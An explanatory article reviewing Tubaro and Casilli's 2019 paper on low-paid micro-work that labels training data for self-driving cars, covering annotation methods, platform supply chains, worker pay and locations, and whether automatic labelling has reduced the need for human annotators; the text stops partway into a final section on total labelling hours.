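# Tubaro and Casilli (2019) on micro-work, artificial intelligence and the automotive industry

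## What is micro-work, and why do self-driving cars need it?

Micro-work consists of small, standardised data tasks that online platforms hand out to many people, usually at a fixed price per task. A worker might outline the cars in a photograph, transcribe a few seconds of speech or flag an offensive post. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) buy a lot of micro-work because many of their programs learn from examples that people have labelled. *Micro-work, artificial intelligence and the automotive industry* (2019), a paper by the sociologists Paola Tubaro and Antonio Casilli, is about one large group of buyers, the developers of self-driving cars. Its main claims are that making AI takes a great deal of low-paid human labour, and that the car industry will still need this labour after the early years of the technology.

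The paper appeared in September 2019 in the *Journal of Industrial and Business Economics* (volume 46, issue 3, pages 333–345). Tubaro and Casilli put a free copy in HAL, the French open archive. Tubaro worked for the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in a computer science laboratory at Paris-Saclay. Casilli worked at Télécom Paris, an engineering school.

### The debate about jobs

Economists had by then been debating for some years how many jobs AI would destroy. The best-known forecast was Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The future of employment*, which circulated from 2013 and was published in a journal in 2017. Casilli's lecture slides, *Automation, fauxtomation, and the future of work*, reduce it to the question "47% of jobs gone by 2030?" This is harsher than the original, whose subtitle refers only to how susceptible jobs are to computerisation. By contrast,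 David Autor argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that machines also complement workers, because when a machine takes over part of a job, the parts that still need a person can become more valuable.

The sociologists Tubaro and Casilli cite both works but thought both had left something out. They explain this most clearly in a follow-up from the next year, *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020). There they write that pessimists and optimists alike look almost only at what AI will do to other industries, and that few people ask who works to produce the AI.

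Debates about automation usually treat the self-driving car as a threat to people who drive for a living. People can argue about how many drivers will lose their jobs without mentioning those who label the street images. Studying the labellers doesn't settle that argument, but their work would still be needed even if Frey and Osborne were entirely right about drivers.

### Micro-work and its neighbours

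The most famous micro-work platform is Amazon's Mechanical Turk. According to Tubaro and colleagues, Amazon built it to remove duplicates from its own product catalogue, then opened it to outside clients. "Micro" refers to tasks that people can do quickly and easily, and that they still do more efficiently than computers.

Micro-work differs from other work that comes through an app or a website, though people often group them together. Online freelancers also work remotely, but a client picks a particular designer or programmer and entrusts that person with a whole project. Micro-work goes to an undefined crowd. The client doesn't know who did which piece, and any worker can replace any other. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms also coordinate jobs online, but workers have to be physically present to do them.

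The categories overlap slightly. Some micro-work platforms occasionally offer translations, which look more like freelancing, and some pay people to go into shops and photograph the products on the shelves. Tubaro and colleagues still want to keep the categories separate because only micro-work is directly linked to the production of AI, a link that figures for "online work" as a whole don't show.

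Outsourced labelling is closely related to micro-work and especially important for cars. In *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data*, a study whose longer German version Tubaro and Casilli cite, Schmidt (2019) found that most car companies send their labelling to two types of specialised firm. Some are platforms, with large groups of freelancers working from home all over the world. Others are outsourcing firms, which train and employ people at their own sites, typically in developing countries. Outsourcing firms have more control over their workers but cope less well with sudden jumps in demand. Strictly speaking, their employees aren't doing micro-work, even when their tasks are the same as those of the freelancers.

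### Learning from labelled examples

Suppose a camera on a test car records a wet street at dusk, with a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. The computer receives the picture as a grid of numbers for the colour of each pixel, with nothing to identify which pixels show the pedestrian.

Pedestrians vary too much in shape, clothing and posture for a hand-written rule to recognise them well, so developers mostly use supervised learning, which means training a program on examples paired with correct answers. They collect many pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an image and *y* is the correct answer given by a person, and look for a function *f* such that *f*(*x*) is close to *y* across all of them. In practice, *f* is a neural network with a huge number of adjustable values. The training procedure measures how far the network's output is from the human answer and adjusts the values to reduce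 the error. After enough rounds, the network should also give good answers for images that nobody has labelled.

Humans supply *y*. In a more everyday example from Tubaro and Casilli (2020), French micro-workers circled tomatoes and carrots in photographs of meals. An algorithm can then use the outlines to compare tomatoes across many pictures and identify what they have in common.

Some methods don't need labels. In unsupervised learning, a program sorts data into groups by similarity alone. It might well group upright, narrow, moving shapes together, but it couldn't identify them as pedestrians. In 2020, Tubaro and colleagues judged that unsupervised learning was unlikely to replace supervised learning, because there are many tasks that unsupervised methods can't do.

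### From the camera to the model

The images are relatively easy to record. According to Schmidt, they are typically stills from video shot in traffic. The carmaker doesn't have to do the driving itself. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company, all involved in the Swedish car industry. One interviewee described a contractor that drives around collecting data. Another said that the team specifies in writing how much data it needs and in what mix.

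Cars record far more than people can label, so somebody has to choose which data to annotate. Practitioners told Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) that some teams could annotate only 20% of what they had collected. Their study, *RE for AI in Practice*, is based on 19 interviews in Europe between September 2024 and February 2025. A sensible team chooses deliberately. One of the Swedish developers explained that their model also estimates the uncertainty of each answer, and that they use those estimates to decide which images to add. Our dusk scene would be a good candidate, since a model trained mostly on whole pedestrians in daylight will be uncertain about one who is only half visible in the dark. Variety is harder to measure than quantity, and another interviewee wondered how anyone could tell whether a dataset covers enough different children, as opposed to just enough children. Teams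 use simulation for scenes that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

The chosen image goes to an annotator, along with written guidelines. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), a study of annotators in India, describes training materials with sample tasks, software instructions, and a step-by-step guide to jobs such as drawing a box around a pedestrian. Dave Lee of the BBC watched the work at a company in Kenya, and FlowingData's *cheap labor to power artificial intelligence* (2018) quotes his report. A worker named Brenda loads a picture and uses the mouse to trace nearly everything in it, including people, cars, signs, lane markings and the sky, which she labels as cloudy or bright.

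### What the annotator marks

How much the car's software can learn from our street scene depends on the kind of annotation the client orders.

The simplest label is a category tag, which applies to the whole picture, such as "dusk", "rain" or "contains a pedestrian". From tags, a program can learn to sort images, and perhaps to recognise the conditions it is driving in. But it doesn't learn to locate pedestrians, which the car must do to avoid them.

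For that, the annotator draws a bounding box, a rectangle around each object with a label attached. The software can then learn to find objects and their rough positions in the picture. But a rectangle fits a person badly, so the box around our pedestrian will also include some wet road and a bit of the van. A flat rectangle also doesn't directly show how far away the person is.

A cuboid, or 3D box, adds depth. Drawn around the van, it shows the van's length, width and height, and which way it is facing. This helps the software estimate how much room the van takes up on the road and where it might go next. Annotators also label 3D data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light and produces a cloud of points. Labelling in 3D needs better tools than drawing rectangles does. An interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues about one case in which the lack of 3D annotation features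 led to mistakes about the drivable area when the team tested an autonomous vehicle.

A polygon follows an object's outline, so the software can learn an irregular shape, such as a cyclist with a trailer, without the background a box would include.

Semantic segmentation is the most detailed form of annotation. The annotator assigns every pixel to a category, such as road, pavement, person, vehicle or sky. This suits the parts of a scene that don't fit neatly in a box. For example, a self-driving car has to detect where the road surface ends and the pavement begins, all the way along. According to Schmidt, fully segmenting a single image can take a person up to two hours, and car companies want images in bulk.

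Around 2019, a machine learning specialist guessed on the blog of Lionbridge, a micro-work company, that pixel-accurate labelling was becoming the norm and that bounding boxes might eventually disappear. But in 2022, drawing a box around a pedestrian was still a stock example in the training of Indian annotators. That makes sense, since a box is much faster to draw and a rough position is enough for many purposes.

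### Checking the labels

For the pedestrian behind the van, annotators must decide whether the box should cover only the visible half or the whole person, including the legs they can't see. Guidelines may say to mark only visible parts, but a researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators will still interpret that differently. Saeeda and colleagues also give the example of whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. If some annotators say yes and others no, the network receives contradictory labels for nearly identical pictures.

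At a workshop that Heyn and colleagues held to check their findings, the Swedish practitioners gave consistency the most votes of any annotation problem and gave pixel precision none. One developer described hundreds of annotators interpreting the same specification in their own ways, so that the same type of object was labeled differently from one image to the next.

Companies therefore have several people review the same work, and some measure how far the annotators agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by luck:

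κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark ten of 100 shapes as pedestrians, but only five of those shapes are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 shapes, even though each rejects half of the pedestrians the other marked. Because both label most shapes "not a pedestrian", they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.44.

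In 2021 and 2022, Heyn and colleagues had the impression that practitioners weren't yet using such tests. The people Saeeda and colleagues interviewed about three years later did use them, but the samples are so small that this only hints at progress. Kappa also measures only how much labellers agree, which doesn't show that their labels are correct. For a truly ambiguous scene, there may be no correct label.

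Much of the checking happens in conversation. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) describes a project in Bulgaria in which workers drew polygons on photographs of vehicles, apparently for insurance companies. If the polygons weren't good enough or were inconsistent, a supervisor called the annotators into the office and worked alongside them for a few hours. Checking is one of the things teams cut back on when time is short. One team in the 2025 study reduced its manual checks from 10% of the data to 5%.

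### Training, testing and going round again

Once the labels pass, our image joins the training set. The developers keep other labelled images apart to test the network. A network can do very well on pictures it has already seen by fitting their peculiarities, so only new pictures show whether it has learned what a pedestrian looks like. The test images need human labels too, because the developers score the network by comparing its answers with those labels.

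If the network finds daytime pedestrians but misses half-hidden ones at dusk, the team looks for more scenes of that kind. A Swedish developer described the work to Heyn and colleagues as a continuous cycle of logging data, annotating it, training models and studying the statistics, with the results going back to the people who select the data. So carmakers need new labels repeatedly. It is a separate question how long the cycle will need people as software takes over more of the annotation.

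### Driver assistance and autonomous vehicles

"Self-driving" covers two different products. Driver assistance supports a human driver by keeping the car in its lane, reading traffic signs or braking for pedestrians. The driver remains responsible and may still react in time if the system misses someone. An autonomous vehicle drives itself, at least in some places and conditions, with no human at the wheel ready to take over.

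In their abstract, Tubaro and Casilli write about "autonomous and connected cars" and don't mention driver assistance. A connected car exchanges data with the outside world, whether a person or software is driving.

Driver assistance and autonomous driving both rely on perception software that learns from annotated images, and Heyn and colleagues call the first a pre-stage to the second. So even a carmaker that never sells an autonomous vehicle will still need people to mark pedestrians in images.

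## What did Tubaro and Casilli claim, and what evidence supports it?

In their abstract, Tubaro and Casilli make five claims about the people who label data and the companies that pay for it:

- Producing AI takes a lot of labour, especially from low-paid "micro-workers" who annotate, tag, correct and sort data.
- The car industry is one of the largest clients for this work, notably because it is developing autonomous and connected cars.
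- Micro-work has a place in long supply chains, where technology companies compete with traditional car firms.
- The need for micro-work is structural, so it will continue as the sector develops.
- The workers live in different countries and speak different languages, so researchers have to study global and local platforms together.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. If thousands of people are labelling street images, that's already good evidence that self-driving cars take a lot of human labour. Showing that the car industry is one of the largest clients is harder, because it means comparing the industry with others. The claim of structural need is a forecast, so evidence from 2019 could make it plausible, but later events are a better test.

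Tubaro and Casilli use the car industry to illustrate a wider argument about AI. Their abstract gives no figures for workers, pay or spending, but the Florian Schmidt study they cite has many.

### How Schmidt studied the platforms

Schmidt teaches design and media theory at HTW Dresden, a German university of applied sciences. In late 2017, a group of German crowdsourcing platforms noticed that clients suddenly wanted huge amounts of training data for autonomous vehicles, and Schmidt's study grew out of that observation. He did his research in 2018 and published the long German version in February 2019, a few months before Tubaro and Casilli's paper came out.

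According to Schmidt, academics had written little about the subject, so he read the platforms' advertising, press releases and worker forums, and logged in as a worker to see some of the tools. He used Alexa, a web traffic service, to estimate which countries the workers came from. He also interviewed the chief executives of six platforms and five people who did the labelling.

All five workers used Spare5, a platform run by the American company Mighty AI. Three were Venezuelan, and the others lived in Brazil and Italy. Mighty AI had recommended most of them because they were particularly successful, and Schmidt acknowledges that they don't represent the workforce as a whole. They told him that they enjoyed the work and trusted the company, but less successful workers might well have disagreed. The five workers' complaints are more informative, since even this favoured group was frustrated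 that they sometimes logged in and found no tasks.

All six chief executives expected demand for labellers to keep growing, but they sold labelling and so had a reason to be positive. They were in a better position to describe how their companies worked than to predict demand.

### From the carmaker to the annotator

The car industry sorts its suppliers into tiers. A carmaker such as Volvo buys from tier 1 suppliers, which buy from tier 2 suppliers. Saeeda and colleagues class the annotation company in their study as tier 2. Before their main interviews, they tested their questions on a tier 1 firm that dealt with annotation requirements and a tier 2 firm that produced the annotations.

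A carmaker might order a camera system from a supplier, which then orders labelled images from a platform. The platform may do some of the work with its own freelancers and pass the rest to an outsourcing firm in a developing country, which leaves several companies between the carmaker and the person labelling the images. The chain can also be much shorter. Schmidt found that some clients in the car industry still gave out tasks directly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

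On Mechanical Turk, the client writes the instructions, provides the tools, selects and trains the workers, checks the results and pays for them. Amazon mainly supplies the marketplace. Schmidt concluded that such general platforms couldn't deliver the precision most car clients wanted. New specialists had therefore appeared, including Mighty AI, Hive, Playment, Scale and understand.ai. Within four years, these five had raised $55 million in venture capital.

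The specialists guaranteed their clients at least 99% accuracy, but the value of that guarantee depends on how a company measures accuracy. A distant pedestrian can take up less than 1% of the pixels in a street image, so annotators could label 99% of the pixels correctly and still miss the pedestrian.

To keep their promise, the specialists managed their workers much more closely than Mechanical Turk did. They trained new workers, who had to "level up" before they could do the better-paid tasks. The platforms tracked each worker's accuracy and sent certain jobs to groups they had already trained. They alternated human and automated checks of the results.

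This made some things better for workers. The platform paid them every week, whereas on Mechanical Turk they had to worry about clients who paid late or not at all. The instructions were clearer, and staff answered questions. But a worker who moved to another platform lost the rank they had earned. The platforms also took a legal risk by treating workers as independent contractors while training them and assigning their work. Workers brought a class action over this against another platform, CrowdFlower, in 2012 and settled in 2015.

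Tubaro and Casilli call micro-workers' contribution "inconspicuous", and the specialist companies' branding fits that description. Mighty AI used its own name with clients but recruited workers under the name Spare5. Scale's workers signed up to Remotasks, and Hive's to Hive Work. The companies' websites for clients emphasised AI, while the sites for workers advertised easy money.

Schmidt describes the competition between technology companies and car firms mostly as one among buyers of labelling. Carmakers and their main suppliers were racing against Google, Intel, Nvidia and Baidu, as well as Uber and Tesla. By 2018, 55 companies had licences to test autonomous vehicles in California. Technology firms also sell labelling. On a page for the car industry, Uber now advertises data annotation for training autonomous vehicles.

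Rivalry between clients also creates extra work. Schmidt points out that many of them need very similar images and that sharing a pool of annotated ones would be much more efficient, but they don't share because they are competitors. Some of the labour that Tubaro and Casilli describe therefore comes from companies paying separately for nearly the same labels, rather than from the difficulty of training cars to recognise their surroundings.

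### What 10,000 images cost

Schmidt took his prices from a calculator on Scale's website in mid-2018. Full semantic segmentation cost $6.40 per image. If each image takes the full two hours that a person may need without help from software, an order of 10,000 images gives:

10,000 × $6.40 = $64,000 in revenue

10,000 × 2 hours = 20,000 hours of work

$64,000 ÷ 20,000 hours = $3.20 per hour

The $3.20 has to cover the worker's pay and all other costs, including software, quality checks and sales staff. If the platform paid the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, wages alone would come to $145,000, more than twice what the client pays. At $1.50 an hour, in the middle of the range Schmidt estimated for experienced workers, wages would be $30,000, leaving $34,000 for other costs and profit.

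Two hours is the upper end, so a platform would earn more per hour of work on simpler images. But the example explains why platforms looked for workers in poorer countries and wanted software that would shorten the task. Their tools produced an initial segmentation and then directed the worker to the areas where the software's confidence was lowest. If such a tool reduced the time to 30 minutes, the same order would take 5,000 hours and bring in $12.80 per hour. The platform could then afford the US minimum wage, although it would still save a lot of money by paying $1.50 an hour.

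Companies combined the two approaches differently. Schmidt found that understand.ai invested mainly in software so that it would need fewer people, while Playment put more effort into finding new, cheap workers.

The calculation also gives a sense of how "labour-intensive" the work is. A full-time worker puts in roughly 2,000 hours a year, so 20,000 hours would keep ten people busy for a year. Schmidt writes that every company developing autonomous vehicles needs millions of labelled images. Most won't need full segmentation, and simpler labels were much cheaper. For orders of 10,000 images, Scale charged one dollar for nine annotations in an image. Even so, there is enough work to support Tubaro and Casilli's claim, at least for cars in 2018.

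Clients in a hurry could pay $16 per segmented image instead of $6.40. To deliver quickly, a platform needs many people who are ready to start at any moment. It doesn't have to pay them while they wait, so it benefits from having more workers than tasks. As a result, workers earn less and spend a lot of time looking for tasks.

### Where the workers lived

In 2018, a large share of the people waiting for tasks were in Venezuela. The country had a well-educated middle class with good internet access, and hyperinflation was destroying its income just as the specialist platforms were expanding. Even a small amount in US dollars was worth having. Schmidt's figures show how much the workforce varied between companies:

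| Company | Main locations of workers, 2018 | Size of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Mighty AI (Spare5) | Venezuela, about 75% | 500,000 |
| Hive (Hive Work) | Venezuela, rising from 55% to 75% | 300,000 |
| Scale (Remotasks) | Philippines and India, 31% each | No figure |
| Playment | India | 300,000 |
| Crowd Guru | Almost entirely Germany | 52,000 |
| CloudFactory (outsourcing firm) | Kenya and Nepal | 3,000 |

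These numbers are rough. The platforms reported their own crowd sizes, and many registered users may do little work. Schmidt mostly inferred the locations from website visits, which aren't the same as workers. Many Venezuelans also switched between Spare5 and Hive Work to find tasks, so some people appear in both rows.

Still, the Venezuelan share is so large that the general picture is probably right, and the workers' accounts fit it. The two women Schmidt interviewed in Brazil and Italy said their earnings had fallen a lot since the Venezuelans arrived. One woman's earnings had dropped from $100 a week to $50. Some tasks that used to pay five cents now paid two.

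The table also supports the claim that researchers need to look at several platforms. Someone who studied only Crowd Guru would find a German workforce and a company committed to fair pay, but would miss its competitors' Venezuelan workers, whose labour cost about a tenth as much. Language matters too, though less for street images than for other data. People anywhere can outline a van, but a company that wants its voice assistant to recognise regional accents has to pay people who have those accents. Schmidt found that this work paid much better but came too rarely to live on.

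In France, about 260,000 people did micro-work at least occasionally in 2019, earning an average of €21 a month, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How digital platforms use underpaid microworkers*. These figures come from a separate study by DiPLab, Tubaro and Casilli's research group, and cover all kinds of micro-work. The typical French micro-worker was earning a little extra money, whereas some of the Venezuelans on Schmidt's platforms were supporting a whole family.

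### What they earned

Schmidt estimated that experienced workers made between one and two dollars an hour. He based this on interviews with chief executives and workers and on forum discussions, rather than a survey. The three Venezuelans he interviewed averaged $1.50 to $2 an hour and made $20 to $50 a week, depending on how many tasks they could get. Beginners earned much less because they were slower and the platforms paid by the piece.

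Journalists later found similar pay. Rest of World's *Training Self-Driving Cars for $1 An Hour* (2021) profiles Ramses, a Venezuelan who had labelled trees, lampposts and pedestrians on Remotasks for more than four years. He worked 12 hours a day, seven days a week, and thought the money was good.

Pay wasn't necessarily higher for people with a regular job. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Milagros Miceli and two colleagues visited an annotation company in Buenos Aires in June 2019. It employed about 200 people on steady salaries with benefits, which is unusual in this business. They earned $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum in Argentina at the time, which left them well below the poverty line.

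More recent reports still describe low pay, but they are less specific about cars. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an article by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, quotes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who lives in Medellín, Colombia. She works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. We can't convert this to an hourly wage without knowing how long the tasks take.

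AFP also reports that Remotasks pays about one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, told AFP that it pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. The two statements can't both be true of the same tasks. One cent for hours of work is far below the rates that Schmidt and Rest of World found, so it probably describes the worst-paid tasks rather than normal pay.

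At the other end of the pay range, another Scale subsidiary, Outlier, offers $30 to $50 an hour to people who know biology, Malay or how to program in Spanish. These experts help to improve chatbots, so their pay is a poor guide to what people earn for marking pedestrians. Casilli, whom AFP interviewed, found that most data labellers still live in low-wage countries, although companies have begun to recruit more in America and Europe.

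Schmidt also found that labellers' wages are low for their level of education. All five of his interviewees were well educated. One was training to be a dentist and two were studying engineering. The three Venezuelans had come to depend on the income, whereas the women in Brazil and Italy regarded the work as a hobby. In the abstract of their 2019 paper, Tubaro and Casilli call the contribution of micro-workers "little-qualified". That may be a fair description of the tasks, since most people can recognise a lamppost, but it doesn't fit many of the people who do them.

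### Who were the clients?

Schmidt originally wanted to find out which car companies used which platforms, but he couldn't because the companies treated this as a trade secret. They didn't want competitors to know how far their self-driving projects had come, and they didn't want the public to associate them with crowdsourcing. The platforms had signed strict confidentiality agreements and avoided naming the big brands.

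Many of the street photographs that workers labelled in 2018 showed places near the headquarters of carmakers in southern Germany. Schmidt concluded from this that the German car industry was among the platforms' most important clients.

This, together with the new platforms that worked almost exclusively on autonomous driving, makes it very likely that the car industry was a big buyer, but it doesn't show how big the industry was compared with others. Schmidt picked these platforms because they served the car industry, so their client lists would be misleading even if they were public. Ranking the industries would require knowing what each spent on labelling, including search engine and social media companies, which also need a lot of it. Tubaro and Casilli claim only that the car industry is "one of the largest clients", which is plausible, but Schmidt's evidence doesn't prove it.

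The two companies in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* had a broader mix of work. The researchers hadn't chosen them for any connection to cars. The Buenos Aires company's clients were mostly large companies in the region, including media, oil and technology firms. The Sofia company had about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, who labelled satellite images, food and medical residue, among other things. It paid them per picture or sometimes per annotation. Two companies are far too few to describe a whole market, but they are a reminder that many other industries buy annotation.

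Both companies also labelled vehicles, though apparently not for self-driving cars. In Sofia, annotators drew polygons on photographs of damaged cars and classified the type and severity of the damage. In Buenos Aires, a team counted the vehicles in video from a petrol station. This was a trial for a client that had given the same job to several companies and planned to hire the best one. The team started with the categories car, bus, truck, motorcycle and van, then had to decide whether to count SUVs as cars.

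Guessing the client from the pictures is therefore risky. Schmidt's street scenes are better evidence than a photograph of a dented door, since the location also pointed to the carmakers, but he was still guessing. Asking the workers may not help much either. In Sofia, an annotator called Ali briefed the team on the damaged cars and reviewed its work every day, but he had no information about the product. Only the company's founder had some idea, and she believed it was an app for reporting damage to insurance or car rental companies.

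## Has the need for human labelling lasted?

People still label driving data in 2026, seven years after Tubaro and Casilli wrote that the need for micro-work was "not a transitory, but a structural one". But software now does much of what annotators did by hand in 2018, so the need may have lasted only in part.

The claim has at least three readings. The weakest is that developers will always need some human input. A stronger one is that the total hours people spend on labelling won't fall. A third is that companies will go on outsourcing the work at low pay. A carmaker that replaced hundreds of freelancers with ten well-paid experts would still need human input, but its case would count against the other two readings.

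### Why the work might not run out

The chief executives whom Schmidt interviewed in 2018 expected demand for human labelling to rise because cars would have to cope with more countries, more kinds of weather and different traffic rules. They also expected "validation data" to become the more important market. People produce this data by judging the decisions a car's software has made in traffic. Companies are even less likely to share it with rivals than labelled street images, because it records their own software's mistakes.

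The executives had a commercial interest in the need for labelling, because they were selling it. Uber now owns Mighty AI and makes much the same pitch to carmakers, offering labelling and testing tailored to each region.

Rare events also create labelling work. In 16 of the 19 interviews by Saeeda and colleagues, interviewees raised gaps in the coverage of edge cases, meaning rare or ambiguous scenes that standard guidelines don't settle. A quality expert told them that trying to define such cases only turns up more exceptions. Clients also change their minds after annotators have finished. Someone at an annotation company described adding a new property and sending completed batches back for correction, so images that have already been labelled can need more work.

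Clients also ask for more detail as software improves. Tubaro and colleagues explain that once computers could tell a dog from another animal, clients wanted people to make finer distinctions. The prices they give suggest how much more work this takes: one or two cents to put an image in a category, less than ten cents for a bounding box, and a few dollars for semantic segmentation.

### Preparing, verifying and standing in

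The 2020 study by Tubaro, Casilli and Coville contains a fuller version of the argument. It divides micro-work into three roles.

Workers who do "preparation" produce and label data before developers train a model. Those who do "verification" check the output of a product already on sale. For example, a transcriber called J. spent six months comparing recordings of people talking to a virtual assistant with the software's transcriptions. She corrected the mistakes and tagged any noises that might have caused them. Workers who do "impersonation" stand in for the software. The founders of Julie Desk, a French scheduling assistant, answered every request by hand for eight months before they had a program to do it. The program later got 80% of requests right, but people corrected the rest and approved every reply.

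The argument depends mostly on verification. J.'s corrections could help engineers improve the next version, so releasing a product creates a new source of training data as well as a new job. Even if developers learned to train models without labels, somebody would still have to check the results. Impersonation adds an economic reason, because companies will use people wherever they are cheaper than software.

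The evidence comes from France in 2017 and 2018. The researchers collected 908 questionnaires from workers on the platform Foule Factory and invited 72 of the respondents to follow-up interviews. They also interviewed 14 French workers on international platforms, three African workers with French clients, and three French clients and platform owners. The 2020 paper uses only one of the questionnaire's questions, which asked people to describe their last task.

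The study is good evidence of what micro-workers do, but it can't show that demand will last, because the researchers didn't measure the amount of work over time. They expected from the outset to find a structural need for micro-work, and they acknowledge that they weren't strictly testing this. They cite a forecast by the research firm Cognilytica that the market for producing and annotating data would grow from $500 million in 2018 to $1.2 billion in 2023. But the forecast is of spending, which could rise even if people did less of the labelling.

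Cars barely appear in the 2020 study. In the closest task, which workers called "motocross", they marked roads and tracks in photographs and recorded whether the ground was sand, pebbles or something else. Some thought it was for a video game and others for a census of racetracks. Tubaro and colleagues refer readers to Schmidt and the 2019 paper for self-driving cars. The study therefore supports the general argument about AI, but adds almost no new evidence about the car industry.

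Tubaro and colleagues also attach conditions to the forecast. They write that the need is structural only as long as AI depends on statistical learning and investors keep paying for it, and that even then the work doesn't have to take the form of micro-work on platforms. This is a big concession, since the abstract of the 2019 paper calls the need for *micro-work* structural.

### Labels made by software

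In 2018, software was already drawing rough outlines for annotators to correct, and automatic labelling goes further. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) describes a common approach in which people label a small part of the lidar data, developers train a model on it, and the model labels the rest. Because the software works on a recording, it can use later frames to label earlier ones. If the pedestrian behind the parked van steps out two seconds later, the software can trace her path backwards and estimate where she was.

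Some newer methods don't need the first batch of human labels either. *VESPA* (2025) labels lidar data with the help of a vision-language model, a program that has learned from images and text together. *Drones as Annotators* combines the car's lidar with pictures taken from above. Distant objects are hard to label automatically from the ground because they reflect few laser pulses and take up few pixels. A drone helps, but a carmaker would struggle to fly one over every test car.

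Software can label images much faster and more cheaply than people can. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) compares the two on four image datasets. Software labelled all the training images in 1.27 hours for $1.18. Human labelling takes 6,703 hours, and an annotation service would charge about $124,000.

The labels weren't quite as good, however. The paper gives a detection score per dollar for each approach, which we can multiply by the cost to recover the average score:

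Automatic labels: 0.319 × $1.18 ≈ 0.38

Human labels: 0.00000357 × $124,093 ≈ 0.44

The score runs from 0 to 1, so models trained on automatic labels did about 85% as well as models trained on human ones. Many clients would accept that to save $124,000, but a company whose cars have to detect pedestrians might not. The paper calls automatic labelling "absolutely viable" for VOC and COCO, two datasets of everyday photographs. Only one of the four datasets, BDD, shows driving scenes. The researchers also needed human labels to score the models.

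Software also has trouble applying precise definitions. *AutoExpert* (2025) treats annotating lidar data directly from experts' written guidelines as an open problem. General-purpose models still fell short in driving, where the exact definition of an object can matter for safety. If such methods succeed, people will spend less time drawing boxes, but they will still have to define the categories, for example by deciding whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

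### Training without hand-drawn labels

Developers can also avoid some labelling. In self-supervised learning, they hide part of a recording and train a model to predict it. For example, the model might predict the next second of video from the previous five. The recording contains the right answer, so nobody has to supply one. The model learns a lot about how streets look and how things move, and then needs fewer labelled examples to learn which things are pedestrians. People still label those examples and the data used for testing.

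In simulation, the program that draws a scene can also label it, because it already has the exact position of each object, such as a pedestrian behind a van, and every pixel the object covers. Simulation can also supply rare scenes, and Heyn and colleagues found in Sweden that simulated data is often much cheaper than real data. But people have to design the scenes, and a simulated dusk may differ from a real one in ways that mislead the model. Developers need real images with reliable labels to check for this.

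A more radical option is to train a model to drive directly from recordings of human driving. In the pairs (*x*, *y*) that supervised learning uses, *x* is still the view from the car, but *y* is now what the human driver did with the steering wheel and pedals. The car records both, so no annotator has to mark pedestrians.

This is the hardest method to reconcile with a permanent need for labelling, since it removes the step for which carmakers hired most annotators. People still have to decide which recordings are worth copying, because human drivers make mistakes. Labelled scenes also help developers find out whether a car that braked too late missed the pedestrian or misjudged her speed. This is close to the validation work that the platform executives expected in 2018. Some of the feedback needs no annotator, though, for example when a test driver takes the wheel.

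### What companies still ask people to do

Aurora Innovation, an American self-driving company, uses software and human labellers together. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (Chen, Khaitan and Djuric, 2026) describes how its engineers tried to speed up labelling. A detection program first draws a 3D box around each vehicle. A vision-language model then identifies the vehicle's make, model and generation from photographs and gives its factory dimensions. A human labeller corrects the resulting box.

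Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,821 vehicles that Aurora's professional labellers had annotated. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 98.1% of them correctly. Its length estimates were off by an average of 26 centimetres, compared with 30 for a method that used a standard size for each type of vehicle. In a few cases it was more accurate than the human label. For example, the lidar covered only the rear half of one partly hidden SUV, and the labeller's box was 62 centimetres too short. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

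But the model classified 17% of the vehicles as modified or damaged, and its errors were larger for these. The method also works only for vehicles, because it relies on a factory length, which pedestrians don't have.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method can reduce labelling time, but they don't measure how many hours it saves. They still call 3D labelling a manual, costly bottleneck, and write that methods for learning from limited labels mostly supplement approaches that need a lot of data rather than replace them.

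Saeeda and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners from six companies and four research organisations. The practitioners recommended a similar division of labour, with automation handling repetitive or low-risk tasks and people handling complex and safety-critical scenes. One explained that people can refine the provisional labels that a large general-purpose model produces. An interviewee at a carmaker said that automation should assist annotators, not replace them.

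Companies may not follow that advice if replacing annotators becomes cheap and safe enough. The interviews are also almost two years old. But there was still plenty of annotation work at the end of 2025. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, write that preparing data, including annotating it, is often the most time-consuming phase of developing an AI system. They also mention that annotators still have difficulty with some cases, such as telling a pedestrian from a reflection of one.

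Tesla shows that a company can cut annotators and still need them. According to the broadcaster KVIA, Tesla used an outside firm for labelling until it moved the work in-house to improve quality. By 2021, its team had more than 1,000 people. Fortune (2022) reported that Tesla laid off about 200 workers from its driver-assistance team in June 2022 as it closed an office in California. Most were hourly workers, and many were annotators.

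KVIA linked the cuts to automatic labelling, but noted that Tesla was still advertising annotation jobs. An outside expert told reporters that such companies might keep some people to catch the software's errors, and that employing fewer people saved money. This fits the idea that automation reduces the work without ending it. But Tesla was closing an office and cutting other staff at the time, so we can't attribute all 200 job losses to software. We also can't infer from cuts in 2022 how many annotators Tesla has now.

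### Have the total hours fallen?

All these methods still require some human work, so the claim that this need is structural has held up in its weakest form. But a single employee checking test results would be enough to satisfy that form of the claim. The total number of hours matters much more to workers than whether any work remains.

We can write it as a simple product:

total hours = number of scenes labelled × human hours per scene

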